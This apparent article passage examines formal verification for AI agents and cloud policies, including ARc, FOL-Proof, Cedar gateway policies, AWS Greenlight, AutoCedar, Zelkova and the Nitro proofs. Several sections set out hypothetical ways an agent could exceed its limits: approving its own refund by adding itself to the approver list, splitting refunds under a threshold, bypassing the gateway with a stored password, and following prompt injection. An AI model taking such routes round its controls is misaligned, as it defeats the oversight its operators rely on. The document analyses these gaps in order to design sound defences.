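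A larger test with 152 statements went less well, though the model had no background information about the rules this time. A language model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, and the researchers confirmed by hand that three were too permissive. In the other ten cases, none of the candidates was safe to enforce, but the software returned one anyway because it treats the strictest candidates as safe.

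Acar and Goldweber count these ten cases as abstentions and report that the method was safe for "at least" 149 of the 152 statements. But they inspected only the flagged formulas, so the true number is at most 149. A customer without a reviewer would have received at least 13 formulas (about 9%) that were too permissive.

They also gave machine-checked proofs in Lean that the chosen formulas are safe if the language model never wrongly says yes to a question about a gap. The paper notes that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence", and whether a real model meets the safety condition has to be tested. In the 20-case test, Claude Opus 4.6 said yes 30 times. A solver could check 23 of those answers and found one to be wrong. The same model proposed the formulas, answered the questions and audited the larger test, so it could have repeated one misreading throughout.

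### A grammar in place of a second model

Two translations of a sentence into logic are less likely to share a mistake if only one comes from a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar lists the possible structures of a sentence, and a fixed procedure turns these into logical formulas. An SMT solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

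FOL-Proof allows for ambiguity. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there was one book they all read, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading. It rejects a formula only after a complete search finds no match among the readings it can handle. If the search is incomplete or the sentence has an unsupported construction, FOL-Proof usually abstains.

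In one test, Clark and Katz paired long sentences with 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 incorrect ones that each differed from a correct formula by a single change. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly, while the best language-model judge got 74.4% right. A roundtrip check approved only 0.9% of the correct formulas. The judges and the roundtrip check used small models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, so stronger models would probably do better.

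Clark and Katz also tested a program that answers a logic question only if FOL-Proof has approved the translation of every sentence in the question. On three benchmarks, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions. Like ARc, FOL-Proof achieves a low error rate partly by leaving many cases undecided.

Its few wrong approvals came from grammatically possible readings that people rarely intend. For example, it can read "Some customers do not qualify" as "It is not the case that some customers qualify", which means that no customers qualify.

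FOL-Proof is also far from handling ordinary company policies. It covers a limited part of English, and each new subject needs its own settings, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model. Its logic has no arithmetic, so it cannot compare an employee's length of service with a 12-month limit. Adding arithmetic may be easier than covering the varied sentences people write in policies and chats.

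### Making formal rules easier to review

People can also check formal rules themselves if they can understand them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied this problem with cloud access policies, which are files that set out who may open or change what. Badly configured cloud services have exposed the data of millions of customer accounts. In those incidents, the software followed its instructions exactly, but they differed from what the administrators thought they had written.

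Their tool, PolicySummarizer, first works out an exact pattern for the names of all the files a policy makes available. In one example, a musician wants to share some songs and lyrics, and the exact pattern is more than 4,000 characters long. A language model shortens it to this:

`(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`

The short version covers names that start with `mp3s/A1/` and end in `mp3`, or start with `lyrics/A1/` and end in `txt`. The tool then counts the names, up to a maximum length, that match both the short and the exact pattern, and divides by the number that match either. If the result is below a threshold the user chose, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

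In a user study, the summaries raised accuracy on the hardest sub-task of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%, and 88% of participants preferred them to the raw files. The summaries are plainer than the raw files, but they are still patterns rather than English sentences. A threshold below 100% could also let through a summary that omits the one confidential file that matters.

The 39% is a reason for caution at any company that relies on human review, because someone can read every rule and still misunderstand what the rules allow together. Asking a language model to explain them is also risky. Vatsa and colleagues had reasoning models from 2025, such as Grok 3, predict whether a policy would allow particular requests. The models were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet their written explanations of the policies were fluent and consistent.

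### Has the uncertainty only moved?

*Position* argues for using symbolic checkers when people can specify strict rules, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and mistakes have serious consequences. Compliance checking is among its examples, but most of its evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network trained on the puzzle, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A stronger network, AKOrN, still failed on about 10% of the harder puzzles after 4,096 attempts at each.

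The paper's best argument does not depend on these networks, which are much more specialised than current language models. Even if a model is right 99.9% of the time, its average accuracy does not show which answers are wrong. A program, however, can determine whether a particular finished Sudoku is correct by checking every row, column and box.

But the same paper describes NeurASP, which uses a neural network to read the digits of a Sudoku puzzle from images and a solver to fill in the grid. Its solutions always obey the rules for the digits the network has read. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the solver will solve the wrong puzzle or find no solution. *Position* acknowledges that the failures shift from reasoning to perception.

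Clark and Katz raise the same objection to systems that translate language into logic, which is that the solver moves the risk of error into the translation instead of removing it. The objection is stronger for company policies than for Sudoku, whose rules are short and agreed on by everyone. A policy containing the phrase "about a month", for example, cannot be written as a strict rule until someone decides what the phrase means.

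An and colleagues partly address this problem by noting that people can review ARc's policy model once and reuse it for every conversation. Reviewing 100 rules at five minutes each would take just over eight hours, while reviewing a million translated answers at even ten seconds each would take almost 2,800 hours.

This reply works well for errors in the rules. A wrong rule can affect many customers, but it is wrong in the same way each time, so a test can expose it and one correction fixes it for everyone. The benefit is greatest for a short policy that rarely changes, because reviewers have to understand how the rules interact and repeat the review after every revision.

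The reply does not cover the translation of each new conversation. An auditor may find mistakes in the records later, but nobody reviews the translation before the customer sees the answer. Improving the rules also would not show whether the customer remembered the date correctly.

A company could also spend those eight hours improving the written policy and the instructions for a language-model judge, both of which it could reuse too. The advantage of formal rules is that they always have the same consequences, whereas a judge might apply the same instructions differently to two similar customers. It is still unclear whether this consistency makes up for the errors in translation. Nobody had reviewed the rules in An and colleagues' main benchmark. People did review the rules in the Ryanair study, but it was small and did not include a judge with equally careful instructions.

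## Checking an agent's actions instead of its words

ARc can make mistakes when translating new conversations because it checks sentences. An AI agent also produces tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as look up an order or pay a refund. A tool call already has a name, fields and values, so software can apply formal rules to it without a language model to interpret it.

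### Why tool calls are easier to check

Suppose a furniture shop's support agent refunds a customer $800. In the chat it might write, "I've gone ahead and refunded the full price of your sofa." To check this sentence, ARc would need several language models to work out the order, the amount and whether the refund has already happened. The tool call that pays the refund looks more like this:

`issueRefund(orderId = 7151, amount = 800)`

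The payment software needs an exact order number and amount, so the agent has to supply them. If the agent requests an $800 refund, a checker can compare that amount directly with a $500 limit.

Checking an action is also simpler. ARc's solver has to consider every case that a conversation leaves open, which is why it returns Satisfiable for many answers. A tool call fills in the values, so the software only has to evaluate the rule for one case, much as a spreadsheet evaluates a formula. The solver is still useful beforehand for finding out what a set of rules would allow across all possible calls.

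Tool calls are also a good place to stop an agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model cannot affect the outside world until the program around it runs a tool on its behalf. AWS recommends treating the model as untrusted and putting the controls between the model and its tools. Instructions in the prompt offer weaker protection because the model may ignore them, or an attacker may override them by hiding commands in something the agent reads (prompt injection).

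AWS considers two alternatives insufficient on their own. Developers can fix the sequence of steps in advance, but the agent can't adapt to an unusual request. A person can instead approve each important action, but this slows the agent down, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them carefully.

Companies still need to check answers as well as actions. Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt without taking any action that a rule about tool calls could have blocked. Some tool calls also contain ordinary language. A rule can limit whom an agent emails, but the body of the email is a single text field, and a simple rule cannot detect a false promise in it. Buliani and colleagues describe AWS's automated reasoning as two layers and begin with the one for chatbots, because most young companies build chatbots first.

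Checking tool calls still requires some translation, because someone has to turn "large refunds need a manager's approval" into a formal rule. But this happens when the company drafts the rule, and people can review the result before the agent starts work.

### Cedar policies at the gateway

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation rules, which set out who may do what. AWS's platform for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, has a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once a company attaches Cedar policies to the gateway, it blocks every tool call that no policy permits. A policy for small refunds could look like this:

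`permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)`
`when { context.input.amount <= 500 };`

The principal is the user the agent acts for, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The last line limits the amount. Cedar also has `forbid` policies, which override any `permit` policy, so the order of the policies doesn't matter.

This means every call gets a definite decision, though it may be wrong. ARc returned Impossible when two of Ryanair's refund rules conflicted. If someone wrote the same rules in Cedar as a `forbid` and a `permit`, the `forbid` would override the `permit`, and the passenger whom the airline had denied boarding would not get a refund.

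The gateway's decision also depends on where its input values come from. In one of AWS's examples, a customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Another example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and that date is also an input to the tool call. If the agent supplied the wrong date, the gateway could let a forbidden refund through even though it applied the policy correctly. The shop could prevent this by having the refund software look up the date in its sales records.

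Cedar is simple enough for software to convert its policies into formulas for an SMT solver. A tool called Cedar Analysis uses this to find mistakes that are easy to overlook. AWS gives these examples:

- A policy permits refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. Nobody can have two tiers, so it never permits anything. The writer probably meant "or".
- A policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which includes every order.
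- One policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The first policy has no effect.

If the analysis finds such an error when someone attaches the policies to the gateway, the operation fails and the person gets an explanation.

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a shop discounts orders of at least 50 items but excludes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The policy now allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though an added condition looks stricter. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive. This is valuable because people often make mistakes when they review changes in raw policy files, as the PolicySummarizer study found.

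The gateway also uses the policies to decide which tools to list for the agent. It leaves out any tool that the policies would block in every case.

Administrators can write their rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. The software checks that the draft refers only to real tools and fields, then uses Cedar Analysis to look for policies that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. The model receives the errors and tries again. This process would not catch a refund limit of $5,000 that should have been $500, because both limits are logically consistent.

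### Approval before payment

Cedar has no loops, so the gateway can always reach a decision, usually quickly. Cedar also cannot store information between calls, so the gateway checks each call in isolation. It can therefore enforce a $500 limit on refunds, but not a rule that refunds above $500 require an earlier approval. A developer could add a field called `approved` to the refund call, but then the gateway would be relying on the agent's own claim that the refund was approved. Other software would have to record the approvals and pass them to the gateway.

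Temporal logic can express this kind of rule directly. It adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier point" to ordinary logic. AWS's Byron Cook discusses using it to specify how agents should behave in Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*. Dogwood, an AWS system from 2026, uses temporal logic for sequences such as "approval before payment". In a common mathematical notation, the refund rule is

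□ ((issueRefund ∧ amount > 500) → ◆ approvalGranted)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent tries to refund more than $500, someone must already have granted an approval. Requesting approval is not enough, because the manager might refuse.

The following sequences contain the same three calls in a different order:

| Step | Sequence A | Decision | Sequence B | Decision |
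|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 7151 | Allow | Look up order 7151 | Allow |
| 2 | Request approval for $800; manager grants it | Allow | Refund $800 | Block |
| 3 | Refund $800 | Allow | Request approval for $800; manager grants it | Allow |

In sequence B, the approval comes too late for the refund at step 2, although the agent could now try the refund again.

The gate needs to remember only one fact to enforce this rule. It starts with `approved = false` and changes the value to true when a manager grants an approval. At step *t*, it allows a refund exactly when

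amount*ₜ* ≤ 500 ∨ approved*ₜ*

A short proof shows that no sequence of calls can break the rule. The rule holds before the first call because the agent has not paid any refunds. If the rule has held so far, the next call could break it only by paying more than $500 while `approved` is false. The gate blocks every such call, so the rule holds after every call. Testing could not establish this because an agent with ten tools can make 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 calls, even if we ignore the values it passes to each tool.

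Still, the rule has loopholes. It doesn't require the approval and the refund to concern the same order, so once a manager has approved $800 for order 7151, the agent could refund $5,000 on another. The agent could also pay two refunds of $400 on the same order without any approval. To close these gaps, the rule must match each refund to an approval for that order and amount, and the gate must keep a running total. The gate must also cancel each approval after use, or the agent could pay the same $800 twice.

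In an interview for Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Cook calls this the scariest sort of failure, in which an agent looks correct but a gap in its policy authorises something the designers never intended. Cook argues that formal verification eliminates the risk, but it can do so only for risks that someone has thought to specify. A solver would find the two $400 refunds if someone asked whether an order's total refund could exceed $500 without approval, but the original rule doesn't cover the total.

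### How Greenlight works

AWS announced Greenlight at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. The service helps customers to write rules for their agents and analyses those rules before they take effect. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

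1. Greenlight refuses access to every tool and network destination by default. The customer's team decides which connections to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as business procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to search for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
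4. The team previews each proposed change to find out which scenarios and recorded calls it would block, then accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent, which cannot change them.

The logs can help with rules that nobody wrote down, as AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the conference (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). But logs record what people and agents did, which may not be what the company wanted. If staff often paid refunds of $600 without asking a manager, a language model might infer that this was the policy.

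The search in the third step is Greenlight's main difference from AgentCore's existing policies, which also run outside the agent. In *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, analyst Frank Dickson of Dickson Research explains that Greenlight considers every order in which the agent could call its tools. Greenlight's rules can also depend on what has already happened during a task. It can therefore find permissions that are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination.

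Suppose the shop's agent can request approvals and also update the list of people who may grant them, which might be useful when a manager goes on holiday. With both permissions, the agent could add an account it controls to the list and approve its own refund. Someone who reviewed the permissions one at a time could easily miss this.

A proof has to cover all the scenarios in the model at once, as the proof about `approved` does. Wheatley instead describes the method as proving a rule in one scenario and then trusting it in all the others. That would be a poor argument, because the refund rule holds in sequence A whether or not the gate enforces it.

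The preview in the fourth step shows which of last month's calls a new rule would have blocked. If an approval rule would have blocked 300 of 1,000 refunds, the shop may prefer a higher limit or need more managers to approve refunds. The preview is ordinary testing, and it is informative only if next month's calls resemble last month's.

The team can later give Greenlight records of the agent's recent activity, and it will propose revised rules for approval. Developers start the process by typing `govern my agent` in a coding assistant (Kiro, Claude Code or Codex). Greenlight does not yet support multi-agent systems, but AWS plans to add this.

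### Garman's thousand steps

Garman argued that companies need such a service because small error rates add up. Mzekandaba reports his example of an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps. Over 1,000 steps, he said, it would have about a 35% chance of success. The calculation is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

so the figure is closer to 37%. It assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky and that a single error ruins the task.

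The result depends heavily on the first of these assumptions. An error rate of 0.1% means an average of one error per 1,000-step task. The average would be the same if every task contained exactly one error, in which case none would succeed, or if one task in ten contained ten errors and the rest contained none, in which case 90% would succeed. Errors in real tasks probably cluster, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may act on the misreading for hundreds of steps. Agents can also notice and correct some of their mistakes. The 37% figure is therefore useful as a warning that small error rates matter in long tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict how many tasks will succeed.

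Nor does the calculation show how much Greenlight would help, because the service can stop only errors that break a rule. An agent that sends an $80 refund to the wrong customer may not break any. If the gate stops a share *g* of all errors, and the agent recovers whenever the gate blocks a call, Garman's assumptions give

chance of success = (1 − 0.001 × (1 − *g*))¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of errors the gate stops | Chance of success |
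|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A gate that stops half of all errors would leave a mistake in about two tasks in five, but it could still be worth having if it stops the most harmful errors. For example, a company might tolerate a few badly worded emails from an agent if the gate keeps it from deleting the customer database.

### What the guarantee assumes

Garman told his audience that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". AWS's documentation is more careful, according to Dickson's account in CBINEWS. One page lists the assumptions behind each type of result, including how the analysis treats rounding.

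One assumption is that tools accurately report what they have done. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover that mistake. In the refund example, if the approval tool returned "granted" by mistake, the gate would follow its rule and still let the agent pay $800.

Greenlight also has only the information in the rules and tool calls, so it cannot check whether someone is an administrator unless they include that. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not apply to other spellings. If a rule forbids refunds to accounts marked `closed`, an account marked `Closed` could still get a refund. If a rule permits refunds only to accounts marked `open`, an account marked `Open` would not get a refund, which is annoying but safer.

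The check of what an agent can reach covers only the gateway and runtime (the environment where the agent runs) that the customer specifies. It does not rule out access to another gateway. If a developer also gave the agent a password for the payment system, the agent might be able to pay refunds without going through the gateway. Some checks also end without a conclusion, as in ARc when a problem is too complex.

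Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Info-Tech, asks what happens when an agent tries something no rule covers. Greenlight refuses by default if the team has not approved the tool. If the agent uses an approved tool in an unexpected way, the result depends on how broadly the team wrote the permission. For example, a rule that permits every refund up to $500 would permit a thousand refunds of $499.

Bellamkonda adds that some instructions need human interpretation. A finance department can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to "use good judgement with upset customers" does not specify which calls to block. Dickson thinks turning business intentions into formal rules is the harder problem, because many policies exist only in old folders or in the memories of long-serving staff. Greenlight can show that a company's rules are consistent, but it cannot show that they are the right ones.

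IEEE Spectrum has reported a similar criticism from the computer scientist André Platzer, that translation from English can never be certain. This is true of every system that lets people state rules in ordinary language, including Acar and Goldweber's. A company deciding whether to use such a system also needs to know how often the translation is wrong.

### How often the drafted rules are right

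Greenlight is too new to have a track record, but AutoCedar, a system from the Stevens Institute of Technology, gives some idea of the error rate. It turns written requirements into Cedar policies (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, *AUTOCEDAR*, 2026). AutoCedar is independent of AWS, and Vatsa also worked on PolicySummarizer.

AutoCedar begins by choosing a vocabulary for the policy, such as the types of user and the facts that rules can mention. A language model then writes a small Cedar condition for each requirement. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves or rejects each piece. From the approved pieces, the software calculates which requests the final policy must allow and which it may allow. If *L* is the set it must allow, *U* the set it may allow and *P* the set that the policy does allow, then the policy has to satisfy

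*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*

The language model writes a complete policy, and a solver tests it against these limits. If the policy fails, the model receives a request that the policy handles wrongly and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules. The model gets up to 20 attempts.

The choice of vocabulary can cause errors that the solver will never find. In one example, a musician lets members of her band download an unreleased album. A rule that tests only whether a user has the role "band member" would let members of every band download the album. The policy needs a way to link the album to a particular band and that band to its members. If the reviewer approves the simpler vocabulary, the later checks will not catch the mistake.

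Vatsa and colleagues first tested AutoCedar on 221 tasks for which they supplied both the vocabulary and the limits. It produced a policy within the limits every time, averaging fewer than three attempts and less than five cents per task. On 100 of these tasks, they also varied the feedback the language model received. The model succeeded on 85 without feedback, 94 with the solver's ordinary messages and all 100 with AutoCedar's more specific instructions. Language models are evidently good at satisfying a solver, but this test does not measure whether the limits express what people want.

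Two other tests come closer to measuring that. In the first, the researchers used a program to generate 200 reference policies and had a language model describe each one in English. AutoCedar then tried to recover the policy from the description. In the second, they took 316 access requests from real requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare. AutoCedar had to create its own vocabulary for these. The researchers compared it with the same language model working without AutoCedar:

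| Result | AutoCedar | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference | 178 of 200 (89%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| Requests that the vocabulary could express | 270 of 316 (85%) | 253 of 316 (80%) |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 (99%) | 109 of 253 (43%) |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from the healthcare system, where the language model alone decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. On the other two systems, it was right on 58 of 64, compared with 89 of 89 for AutoCedar. AutoCedar's 99% leaves out 46 requests that its vocabulary could not express. If those count as failures, its score falls to 85%.

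In the first test, AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and the solver proved that each was within its limits. Yet 19 of them differed from the reference policy, and in every case the limits themselves were wrong. In 17 of the 19, or about one in twelve of the completed policies, the limits required the policy to allow something that the reference denied, so a policy with a valid proof still gave someone access that they should not have had.

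Real documents might produce more errors, because the English descriptions in this test were unusually explicit. Human reviewers might catch some of those errors, but Vatsa and colleagues did not test AutoCedar with people approving each piece. They asked 14 people to compare its policies with those of a language model alone, and the participants preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. This shows that people found the policies better for the requests they saw, but it doesn't show that they would notice a missing condition.

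Vatsa and colleagues point out that AWS's drafting tool for AgentCore looks for general faults such as conflicts and impossible conditions, whereas AutoCedar compares the policy with a separate condition for each requirement. However, AutoCedar writes only Cedar policies, so its results are weak evidence about rules such as "approval before payment". Errors may be more common in translating those rules, because the translation also has to get the order of events right and specify which approval belongs to which payment.

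## Where formal methods found users inside AWS

AWS's earlier uses of formal proof started from text that computers already follow exactly, such as program code and the access policies that control who can open a customer's files. They therefore largely avoided translating English. AWS has published the most detail about access policies.

### Who can open this file?

An AWS access policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain requests. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, give an example with three statements:

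1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organisation 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

If *n* is the network a request comes from and *o* is the organisation, the policy allows a request exactly when

(*n* = A ∨ *n* = B ∨ *o* = 2) ∧ ¬(*n* = B ∧ *o* ≠ 1)

An AWS program called Zelkova writes such formulas automatically, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. It doesn't need a language model because each construct in the policy language has one fixed translation. AWS's engineers had to get those translations right once, and Zelkova applies them to every customer's policy.

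IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched on 2 December 2019, uses Zelkova to look for access from outside. (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management.) The customer first chooses a "zone of trust", either a single account or a whole organisation. If *P*(*r*) means that the policy allows request *r*, and *T*(*r*) means that *r* comes from inside the zone, an SMT solver can search for a request that satisfies

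*P*(*r*) ∧ ¬*T*(*r*)

If there is none, the policy lets no outsider in. Trying requests one at a time could not prove this, because there are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses.

A plain "yes, outsiders can get in" would not help much, because many companies share some files with outsiders on purpose. Access Analyzer therefore lists who has access, in short statements that AWS also calls findings. To write them, the software takes the values that the policy mentions and adds "other" for everything else. The example has nine combinations:

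| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The software could report the five allowed combinations separately, but "network A" covers the whole first row. To find such short descriptions, it starts with the broadest one and asks the solver whether the policy allows any request that fits it but none of the narrower ones:

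- **Anyone.** The narrower descriptions are network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2. The policy denies every request that fits none of these, so "anyone" is too broad.
- **Network A.** The policy allows these requests even from other organisations, so this is a finding.
- **Organisation 2.** The policy allows these requests even from other networks, so this is also a finding.
- **Network B** and **organisation 1.** Neither is enough by itself, so the software tries them together. The policy allows that combination, which is the third finding.

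This takes six questions instead of nine, and the savings are usually larger for policies with more fields.

Backes and colleagues call the findings sound because they cover every request the policy allows. (This is unrelated to the soundness score in Amazon's tests of ARc.) A customer who is happy with all three findings can therefore be happy with the whole policy. But the findings can also cover requests the policy denies. For example, "Organisation 2" includes that organisation's requests from network B. An exact finding would have to mention that exception and would be harder to read.

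The researchers tested the method on policies that customers were using. From a random sample of 1,387, they kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. The software took less than half a second per finding for all but one of these policies. For 64% of them, it produced at most a fifth of the possible findings, so its summaries were often short. The test did not measure whether people who read the summaries made better decisions.

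Before Access Analyzer existed, customers who wanted to ask Zelkova their own questions had to work out which property mattered, express it formally and interpret the result. Backes and colleagues replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?", which the software can answer without a specification from the customer. Someone still has to judge whether each finding is acceptable, but a security engineer can do that without knowing formal logic. ARc's customers, by contrast, first need a policy model of their own.

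Access Analyzer's guarantee covers what the policies permit. The tool does not read access logs to check whether an outsider has opened a file, and it has no information about who uses an outside account. According to AWS, it usually analyses a changed policy within about 30 minutes, so an outsider could get in before the customer receives a warning. Customers can avoid this by previewing a policy's effect before they deploy it.

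### How many people use it, and who pays

By 2022, AWS's analysis of access policies was generating a billion solver queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* also reports more than a billion solver uses a day, a total that includes network checks and reasoning about code and hardware.

These numbers are a poor measure of demand. Access Analyzer runs several queries on each policy and repeats them on a schedule, whether or not anyone reads the results. Its findings about outside access are also free, though AWS charges for other features, such as findings about access within an organisation and custom checks on new policies. So for the best-known check, AWS itself decided that a formal model was worth the money, presumably because customers who trust its security store more data with it.

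AWS has since extended the model, because a real request can depend on several policies at once. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe a role called Ace in account 111 that wants to read a file in account 222. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) The file is in a storage container called a bucket, which has its own policy:

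| Bucket's policy | Ace's policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 | None | Deny |
| None | Allows Ace to read the file | Deny |
| Allows account 111 | Allows Ace to read the file | Allow |

In the last case, the bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace. It trusts account 111, whose administrator passes the permission on. If Zelkova analysed the bucket's policy by itself, it would conclude that Ace has no access. The new model therefore asks about that policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account. Provided no policy explicitly denies the request, it succeeds when

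Ace's policy allows it ∧ (the bucket's policy allows Ace ∨ the bucket's policy allows account 111)

Barnett and colleagues could check their model against the software that makes the real decisions. They generated about 1,500 test cases to cover the ways different types of policy can combine, and the model agreed with the software every time. They also wrote a third version from AWS's public documentation. It missed two unusual cases, so AWS changed the documentation. These tests are weaker evidence than a proof, but no one could run even these on Ryanair's refund policy, because no existing program computes the right answer.

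By 2025, the new model was handling about two million requests a week inside Amazon. One security tool uses it to find everyone who can reach sensitive data such as payment and health records. Another tool checks whether proposed restrictions on a whole organisation would block something its applications need. A third checks whether an automated set-up will work in a customer's account before attempting it. The first tool previously combined policies with its own method. Its developers switched even though the new model took about 1.3 times as long, partly because of the evidence that the model matched the real software.

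### Public files and separate networks

Before S3, AWS's storage service, accepts a customer's policy for a bucket, a feature called Block Public Access uses Zelkova to check whether the policy would open the bucket to the general public. *Block Public Access* (2020) describes how the feature proves that a policy admits only trusted users.

The check can do harm by wrongly classifying a bucket as either public or private. In AWS's 2022 set-up, if the solvers produced no answer within 30 seconds, the check treated the bucket as public and locked it. This protected the data but could shut out people who needed it. AWS's engineers gave the example of a smart lock that relies on these checks, whose owner might be unable to get into their home. The engineers kept older solvers running alongside newer ones because an update that was faster on most policies could still time out on a policy that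 had previously been solved within the limit.

Even here, AWS had to define an ordinary word, "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. AWS had to choose that number, much as a shop has to decide whether day 33 is "about a month", but AWS could choose once for all its customers.

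Formal methods also suit computer networks, whose configuration files determine where data can travel. *Using mathematics to validate network configurations* (DaCosta, 2026) describes the analysis of deployed networks to reduce the risk that sensitive data leaks from one partition to another. The analysis is static, so it examines the network's configuration instead of sending test traffic through it. People whose data has to stay in one partition rely on this separation.

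Microsoft also uses formal methods. Its *network verification* page reports that a tool for checking how traffic can flow through all the company's data centres runs more than five billion solver queries a day.

### Keeping customers apart on one machine

Cloud companies save money by running several customers' virtual machines on the same hardware. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart, and a fault in it could expose one customer's data to another. In AWS's hypervisor, a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine does this job by controlling all access to the virtual machines' memory. It runs on every AWS server with a Graviton5 processor, according to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Customers who rent those servers rely on the proofs about the engine, even if they don't know the proofs exist.

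The engineers designed the component for verification from the start, as PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) explains. They wrote it in a restricted form of the Rust programming language and modelled the code's meaning in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

One of the proofs concerns confidentiality. Suppose *s* and *t* are two states of the whole machine that differ only in one customer's private data, so another customer cannot tell them apart. If ≈ means "looks the same to the other customer", the proof has to show that

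*s* ≈ *t* ⇒ next(*s*) ≈ next(*t*)

If this holds for every step, the other customer cannot learn anything about the private data by watching what the machine does. The actual property makes an exception for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. Other proofs show that operations on one virtual machine do not alter another's private data, that the code does what its specification requires, and that it avoids errors such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory.

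The formal proof is about 250,000 lines long. According to the Amazon article *Isabelle/HOL*, much of it consists of specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties. Writing a proof this long for a deliberately small component makes sense only if a great many customers depend on it.

The engineers also used a second tool, Verus, for a smaller part of the work. According to the announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine*, they used it with a logic called Iris to verify the locks and similar mechanisms that coordinate tasks running at the same time. Verus checks Rust code against conditions that programmers write beside it. Amazon Science's *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* gives the example of a function that searches a sorted list. The specification must require that any position the function returns holds the value the user wanted, and that the value is missing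 whenever the function reports "not found". Specifications for code can also be too weak, since without the second condition, a function that always reported "not found" would pass.

According to Saidi, the proofs cover only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, though AWS plans to extend them to other major parts of the component. The guarantee also depends on the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly.

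### Adding language models

AWS has begun to combine these methods with language models in software development. Since May 2026, its coding assistant Kiro has searched software requirements for contradictions. Suppose an app must delete all data as soon as a customer closes an account, but must also keep payment records for seven years. Logic can show that the app cannot meet both requirements. Requirements are usually written in English, so this use has the same translation problem as ARc.

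Project C2 looks for faults in finished code instead. Brooker (2026) explains in *Project C2* that systems made of many computers can fail when messages arrive in an unusual order. Three machines using Paxos, a method for agreeing on one value, can process a single round of messages in more than 90,000 orders, even if no message is lost or repeated. A test that tries a few hundred orders could easily miss the one that causes a failure, but at AWS's size, one-in-a-million errors happen thousands of times a second.

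C2 combines language models with automated reasoning to search for such faults. AWS tried the technique on 22 popular open-source projects and found more than 800 bugs. They ranged from bugs that might lose a few bits of data to ones that could take a whole system offline, so the total gives little indication of how much harm they would have done. AWS is also using C2 on its Aurora and DynamoDB databases and its Elastic Block Store storage service, and in late November 2026 it offered access to a limited number of customers.

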